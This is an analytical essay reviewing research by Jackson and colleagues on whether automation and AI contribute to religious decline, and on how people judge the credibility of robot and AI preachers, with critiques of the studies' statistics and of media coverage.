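Another supplementary study tests a different explanation, that people who work in AI spend their days on problems that don't bring religion to mind. One group rated how often people use AI for 21 kinds of challenge, and a separate group of religious people rated how important each challenge made religion feel. Challenges with higher ratings for AI use tended to have lower ratings for religion's importance (r = −0.51). Medicine showed the opposite pattern. Jackson and colleagues interpret this as a difference between practical "how" questions and existential "why" questions.

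They count the result as further support for their hypothesis, but it also makes the instrumental account less convincing. Religious participants gave "making sense of the world" an average of 5.29 out of 7, and "assisting with your work" only 3.65. If believers mainly want meaning from religion, a machine that helps them at work is a poor substitute. Jackson could reply that believers don't always know why they pray, and they do pray more when they are ill or poor.

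Jackson and colleagues concede that their theory covers only part of what religion offers. People also turn to religion for moral guidance and purpose, and they generally dislike machines making moral decisions. Religion may therefore last as a moral institution even if automation takes over its practical uses. The researchers leave this open, because people are starting to use AI in moral decisions and church scandals have damaged some people's trust in religious morality.

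### "Partly explain" and "the real driver"

In the abstract, Jackson and colleagues write that automation "can partly explain" modern religious declines. The title omits "partly", and at the end of the paper they call automation a "crucial and overlooked mechanism". In statistics, one variable "explains" another if it helps predict it, but most readers will take the word to mean that automation caused the decline.

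Big Think went further and said the researchers had identified automation as "the real driver" of the trend. It also called the four observational studies experiments and left out the actual experiment, although it warned that the studies could not prove causation. The campaign site Atheist Republic then called automation "a primary driver" and reproduced a social media post with Big Think's wording. Chicago Booth Review, published by the business school where Jackson then worked, was more careful and called automation "one potential factor".

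The sociologist Evan Stewart, writing for The Society Pages, was most surprised by the experiment. He quoted the paper's statement that reading about AI led to "greater reductions in religious conviction". The researchers did not measure conviction beforehand, so they could not have observed a reduction.

### A decline that began before robots

Nobody seems to have published a replication or detailed critique of the 2023 study. The most useful comparison is a broader account of secularization, *The three stages of religious decline around the world* (Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues, 2025), which uses surveys from 111 countries to compare adults under 40 with older ones. In very religious countries, such as Senegal, the younger adults differ mainly in attending services less. In moderately religious ones, such as the United States, they also consider religion less important and are less likely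 to belong to one. In very secular countries, such as Denmark, the main remaining difference is that fewer of them belong to a religion. Stolz and colleagues infer that generations give up the most demanding parts of religion first, and estimate that the whole process takes about 250 years.

Much of this agrees with Jackson. In an interview with Kalina Anguelova, Stolz explained that people need religion less because they have medicine, insurance and the welfare state, which is close to the idea of instrumental value. Stolz and colleagues also suggest that parents keep teaching religion but stop acting on it, so their children believe less.

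But this account doesn't require robots. Religious attendance in Europe began to fall in the 19th century, before industrial robots existed. The account also suggests another explanation for Study 1. The importance of religion should fall fastest in countries at the middle stage, and very religious countries, which tend to have few robots, may not have reached it yet. Adjusting for wealth would only partly remove this problem. On the other hand, Denmark and Sweden have many robots but are already so secular that religion has little room to decline, which could make the effect of robots look smaller than it is.

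Jackson predicts that automation will speed up religious decline. Stolz and colleagues cannot settle whether it does, because they have at most 40 years of data for any country and assume that the decline always runs at the same speed. They also do not establish what starts the decline. David Voas, who developed the original version of the theory, told Religion News Service that religion is clearly declining but that "it's not so clear why".

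Recent trends fit Jackson's prediction only loosely. According to Pew Research Center's *How religion declines around the world* (2025), the share of people with a religion fell by at least 5 percentage points in 35 countries between 2010 and 2020. It fell 17 points in Australia and 13 in the United States, both of which have many robots. But it also fell 17 points in Chile, which ranks 50th of 68 countries for robots in Jackson and colleagues' study. Chile had roughly 65 industrial robots in a typical year of the study. Iceland, one of their examples of rapid decline, had roughly 25 and ranks 56th. A general tendency can have exceptions, but something other than robots must have caused some of the steepest falls.

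These figures measure religious affiliation rather than belief. Deseret News (2025) reports that 92% of religiously unaffiliated Brazilians believe in God, compared with 10% of unaffiliated Swedes. The figures also end in 2020, before ChatGPT's release, so they cannot be used to test the forecast that automation will speed up secularization over the rest of the century.

Jackson does not expect religion to disappear. He and his co-authors write that it is becoming more polarized across world regions, and in a video for Chicago Booth Review he suggests that automation may increase this polarization over time. Birth rates could have a similar effect. Stolz and colleagues note that the most religious countries also tend to have the fastest-growing populations, so the world could become more religious for some decades even as the countries with the most robots become less so.

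## Robot preachers, credibility and generative AI: 2023 to 2026

In 2017 a Lutheran church in Wittenberg installed a robot that reads blessings in five languages. In 2019 the Kodaiji temple in Kyoto introduced Mindar, an aluminium and silicone robot preacher that resembles the Buddhist deity of mercy. These robots allowed Jackson to run experiments on questions that surveys on credibility-enhancing displays (CREDs) could not settle.

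In the paper that resulted, Jackson and colleagues distinguish capability, which is whether someone can do a job, from credibility, which is whether people trust them as an authentic source. Robots become more capable every year, but they are badly placed to give credibility-enhancing displays (CREDs). A robot can go without food for the whole of Lent, but it never eats anyway. People who think that a robot has no beliefs and feels no hardship will learn nothing from its sacrifices.

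The argument depends on what people think of machines. If a congregation became convinced that its robot believed in God and suffered for it, the robot's sacrifices would work as CREDs even if the congregation was mistaken.

### Mindar's audience in Kyoto

At Kodaiji, Mindar preached in one building and a human preached next door. The researchers surveyed visitors as they left either building, and excluded 24 who had come specially to see Mindar, leaving a sample of 398. Each person received 1,000 yen (about $8) and could donate any of it to the temple. Of those who had heard Mindar, 68% gave something, compared with 80% of those who had heard the human. Visitors also rated the human preacher as more credible, at 3.51 out of 5 against 3.12 for Mindar.

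The researchers did not randomly assign visitors to a building, and only 39% of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62% of the human preachers' audience. However, belief in God did not clearly predict who donated, and the gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for it. The difference in sermons is a bigger problem. Mindar always gave the same 25-minute sermon with audiovisual effects, while the human preachers varied theirs and used no effects, so some visitors may have disliked the presentation rather than the robot.

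The figures for earlier donations are also inconsistent. The researchers write that 64% of the sample had already donated during their visit, but they put the share at 26% for Mindar's audience and 44% for the human's, which cannot average 64%. The numbers would fit if 26% and 44% were the shares who had not donated. In that case, a larger share of Mindar's audience would have donated before the survey. The adjustment for earlier donations would work equally well either way.

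Among visitors who thought highly of human preachers, the odds of donating were 77% lower for those who had heard Mindar, while visitors with a low opinion of human preachers showed almost no gap. Jackson and colleagues take this as support for the role of credibility. However, the gap did not depend on how credible visitors rated Mindar. If people gave less because they did not find Mindar credible, those who did find it credible should have given about as much as the human preacher's audience.

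### A randomised test in Singapore

The second study removed both of the main problems. Over two weeks at a Taoist temple in Singapore, the researchers randomly chose which days a robot would preach and which days a human would. Both delivered the same two chapters of the Tao Te Ching. The 239 visitors who took part each received five Singapore dollars and could donate any part of it.

The robot's audience gave less money and was less willing to hand out flyers for the temple or pass on the sermon's message. On five-point scales, visitors rated the robot 1.15 points less credible than the human, and the temple 0.80 points less credible on days when the robot preached.

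The researchers randomly assigned a preacher to each day, so everyone who came on the same day heard the same one. Anything unusual about a day, such as heavy rain or a large family visit, could therefore affect many participants at once. The analysis treats participants as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The difference in donations (p < 0.001) would probably still be significant if the analysis accounted for this, but the results for flyers (p = 0.03) and for passing on the message (p = 0.049) might not be.

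Donations depended on what people thought of the temple. After accounting for that, the researchers found no clear link between people's opinion of the preacher and how much they gave. Visitors may have blamed the temple for using a robot more than they blamed the robot.

People might also think less of a temple with a robot preacher because they assume that it is rich or that its monks are lazy. In a pilot study with 100 online participants, Jackson and colleagues told some of them about Mindar and found no difference between them and the rest in how wealthy they thought Kodaiji was or how hard they thought its monks worked. This is only weak evidence against those explanations, because the participants had only read about the temple and had no money to give it.

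### The sermon and the label

In the third study, 274 Christians in the United States read the same short sermon about God's power, which Jackson had written. Some were told that a preacher had written it, and others that an AI program had. Participants imagined hearing it at their own place of worship and rated how committed they would feel to their church and to Christianity. Ratings averaged 6.41 out of 10 in the preacher group and 5.41 in the AI group.

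The words were identical, so only the label can explain the difference. That makes this the best controlled of the three comparisons, but it is also the least realistic, because nobody gave anything or went anywhere.

The researchers also measured mind perception, or how far people see something as able to think, decide and feel. Participants rated the AI's mind at 3.28 out of 10 and the human author's at 8.57. In the researchers' statistical model, people who saw less mind in the author found the author less credible and less likable, and both predicted lower commitment.

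The model is plausible, but the link between mind and credibility is almost true by definition. The researchers measured mind by asking whether the author could think and plan, and whether the author could feel hunger and thirst. One of their three questions about credibility was whether the author believed the sermon's message. Someone who thinks a program cannot think is unlikely to answer that it believes the message.

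In Singapore, visitors who saw relatively little mind in robots rated the robot preacher 1.48 points less credible than the human. Those who saw more mind in robots still rated it less credible, but by only 0.84 points, and their view of the temple fell about as much as everyone else's. Jackson and colleagues suspect that there may be no conditions under which a robot becomes fully credible as a religious figure.

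### From "may" to "never"

Jackson presented the findings to a wider audience in Scientific American's *The In-Credible Robot Priest and the Limits of Robot Workers*. According to the essay, people who saw Mindar were "12 percent less likely" to donate. But 68% of them donated, compared with 80% of the comparison group, so the difference is 12 percentage points and they were 15% less likely to donate. The essay uses the same phrase for the flyers in Singapore, which 18% of the robot's audience and 30% of the human's agreed to circulate. That difference is also 12 percentage points, but the robot's audience was 40% less likely to agree. The essay therefore understates both relative differences and makes them look equal.

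The flyer percentages, 18% and 30%, do not appear in the academic paper's text. The odds ratio printed there, 0.73, seems to be a mistake, because those percentages imply a ratio of about 0.5, which agrees with the regression coefficient printed beside the 0.73.

The essay also makes much stronger claims than the paper. The researchers propose in the paper that robots "may have limited influence" in work that requires high credibility. According to the essay, some jobs "will never succumb to robot overlords", and robot priests will never outperform human ones. Three studies of how people reacted to a novelty cannot support claims about what will never happen. Jackson seems to know this. In a Chicago Booth video, he points out that people used to distrust algorithms and now often trust them more than experts, and he concedes that AI's difficulty in such professions "could change in the next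 10 years".

He extends the argument to teaching, journalism and politics. He argues that students need teachers who care about what they teach, and that rich children may end up with human teachers who use AI while poor children get AI alone. People are less likely to believe AI-generated headlines. He also argues that the Gettysburg Address would not have moved anyone if a robot had delivered it.

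The case for politics is the most convincing of these, since voters, like worshippers, often have to take a speaker's sincerity on trust. In teaching, the importance of sincerity varies more. A pupil can check a step in algebra, so it matters little whether the teacher believes in it, but one who doubts that algebra is worth learning may still need to see an adult who cares about it.

The essay recommends that people in these jobs use AI as an assistant, because the public will trust a human who does. Jackson's own third study gives some reason to doubt this. Participants imagined the AI's sermon at their usual place of worship and expected to feel less committed, even though many of them presumably pictured their usual preacher reading it.

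In the video, the narrator and Jackson mistakenly describe the third study as being about sermons supposedly composed by ChatGPT. The researchers ran it before ChatGPT came out, and told participants only about an "AI program". None of the three studies tested how people respond to a sermon that a language model actually wrote.

### Power without a mind

Jackson's two papers from 2023 can seem to contradict each other. He argues in the study of religious decline that AI threatens religion because people see it as almost supernatural, but in the study of preachers he argues that AI fails in that role because people don't find it credible.

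The two claims are about different qualities, because people can think that a machine has great power and still deny that it has a mind, as they do with a vaccine or a dam. A farmer does not need an automated irrigation system to believe in anything, but a farmer who wants to learn how to live as a Christian probably wants a teacher who believes. So AI can provide some of the practical help that people used to ask God for without being able to pass on faith in him.

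Robot preachers and practical help from AI could both weaken religion, but practical help could do so far more widely, because it can reduce people's need for prayer whether or not any church approves. A robot preacher can only have an effect where a temple or church installs one, and few have. If automation has contributed to religious decline so far, robot preachers can account for almost none of that contribution.

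Given this distinction, Jackson's theory predicts that if people start to see minds in AI, machines should become somewhat more credible as preachers. They should also become stronger rivals to gods, whom believers value partly for their helpful mental powers.

### Minds in chatbots

Jackson has said little about generative AI, and his caveat in the video is among his most relevant remarks. His Bluesky posts between April and November 2025 discuss complex technology and the growing negativity of social media, but not chatbots. Organisers announced him as a speaker at the 2026 religion and spirituality preconference of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, but did not give his topic. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other people, few of whom set out to test his theory.

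Many users attribute psychological properties to chatbots. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) reports that experts largely agree that current chatbots are not conscious or that the evidence is inconclusive, and predicts that more users will soon disagree with those experts. People's opinions also seem easy to shift. In the experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), less than five minutes of video about language models as companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to the models.

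Jackson's rating of 3.28 for an AI's mind may therefore be out of date. But a CRED requires a sacrifice as well as a mind, and a chatbot that seems to think and feel still has no money, meals or marriage to give up.

### Asking a chatbot about God

OpenAI reports more than 70 million requests about religion each week, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Sacred and/or Synthetic?* (2026). ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026, so that is less than one request for every ten users, and some of the requests must be for homework.

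Evidence on personal guidance is patchier. In Fortune's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming spiritual advisers for millions, data shows* (2026), religion scholar Morgan Shipley cites a Pew survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five under 30, used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Much of that support may not be spiritual. IBTimes UK's *Should You Confess Sins to AI?* (2026) is more directly relevant to religious guidance. It covers a survey of nearly 1,800 Latter-day Saints that found growing openness to discussing personal worthiness with AI. Church leaders, meanwhile, warned against treating AI as religious guidance.

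The most detailed study is *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (2026), for which Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 695 American adults in 2025. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often (r = 0.31 in one survey and 0.33 in the other). Age, education, income and politics did not explain the link. It arose mostly because religious people sought moral advice more often from all kinds of sources, including secular ones. They were also somewhat more likely to regard chatbots as moral authorities.

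Part of this correlation may come from how people fill in questionnaires. Participants reported how often they prayed, used chatbots and used other advisers on the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more". Anyone who tends to choose high numbers would appear to pray often and to seek advice often from every source. The correlation was weaker but still present (0.21 and 0.27) when the researchers asked people how religious they were, as one would expect if the shared scale had inflated the result.

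The finding by Zheng and colleagues is compatible with Jackson's work on robot preachers, although they contrast the two. A believer can ask a chatbot whether to forgive a brother, as she might ask a friend or look in a book, and still not want it to preach. The finding fits less easily with Jackson's study in Indonesia, where employees who used AI more were less religious. Those employees used AI for work, though, and neither study can show whether AI changed anyone's faith.

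### Does the credibility penalty persist?

In 2024 Catholic.com launched an AI "priest", then removed the AI's clerical title within two days because of public anger. This one incident suggests that believers object to presenting an AI as a priest, as Jackson would expect.

Boulware (2026), in *Survey*, reports that one in three Americans trust AI as much as a pastor. The other two in three do not, so the finding does not show that the penalty has ended. Some of the one in three may also have little trust in either. A better test would ask churchgoers about their own pastor.

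Anis (2026), in *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI — and millions are listening*, describes AI-made teachers with large online audiences. Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk, told her that AI can help with information but "can't actually transmit spirituality", which is more or less Jackson's position. People may watch a video without becoming more devout, so the size of the audiences does not refute him. Some viewers may not realise that the teacher is artificial. In Jackson's third study the label alone produced the penalty, so an AI preacher who passes for human should suffer none until someone exposes it.

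Chatbots could also weaken religion even if they are not credible and no church installs a robot. If people take their doubts and sins to a chatbot, they spend less time with clergy and see fewer of the sacrifices that clergy make. This follows from Jackson's theory, although he does not seem to have argued it himself.

### Software as an outgroup

Jackson's 2020 argument about panhumanism relied on humanoid robots that could live next door or marry into the family. A chatbot has no body, and people may think of it as a tool or a single companion rather than as a member of a group.

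The third preacher study shows that AI seems less credible than a human even without a body, but it does not show that people see AI as "them". Wang and Peng's survey in China offers only a hint that they do. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by repeating Jackson's bonus game with chatbots in place of the robot workers. If most people come to know AI through companionship, the result might disappoint Jackson, because they could end up counting the chatbot as one of "us".

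### When AI produces the culture

Jackson's three papers do not study what happens when machines write much of what people read and learn from. One concern is that people's work and ideas will become more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in a 2024 experiment that writers who could get ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers considered more creative, but that resembled one another more than the stories of writers without such help. Advice may be converging too. *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*, an Economist article, reports that CEFE AI, a research initiative of several faith-based universities, put 150 personal and ethical questions to 27 language models. The models mentioned religion in only 5% to 16% of answers, whereas people the initiative surveyed thought religious ideas would be relevant at least 45% of the time. David Wingate, a computer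 scientist at Brigham Young University, says in Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) that chatbots encourage users to talk to parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not to a pastor, rabbi or imam. The universities have an interest in the matter, and a chatbot that kept recommending clergy would annoy many users. Still, the pattern matters for the study of cultural evolution, because millions of people who once took such questions to different advisers may now be getting much the same secular answer.
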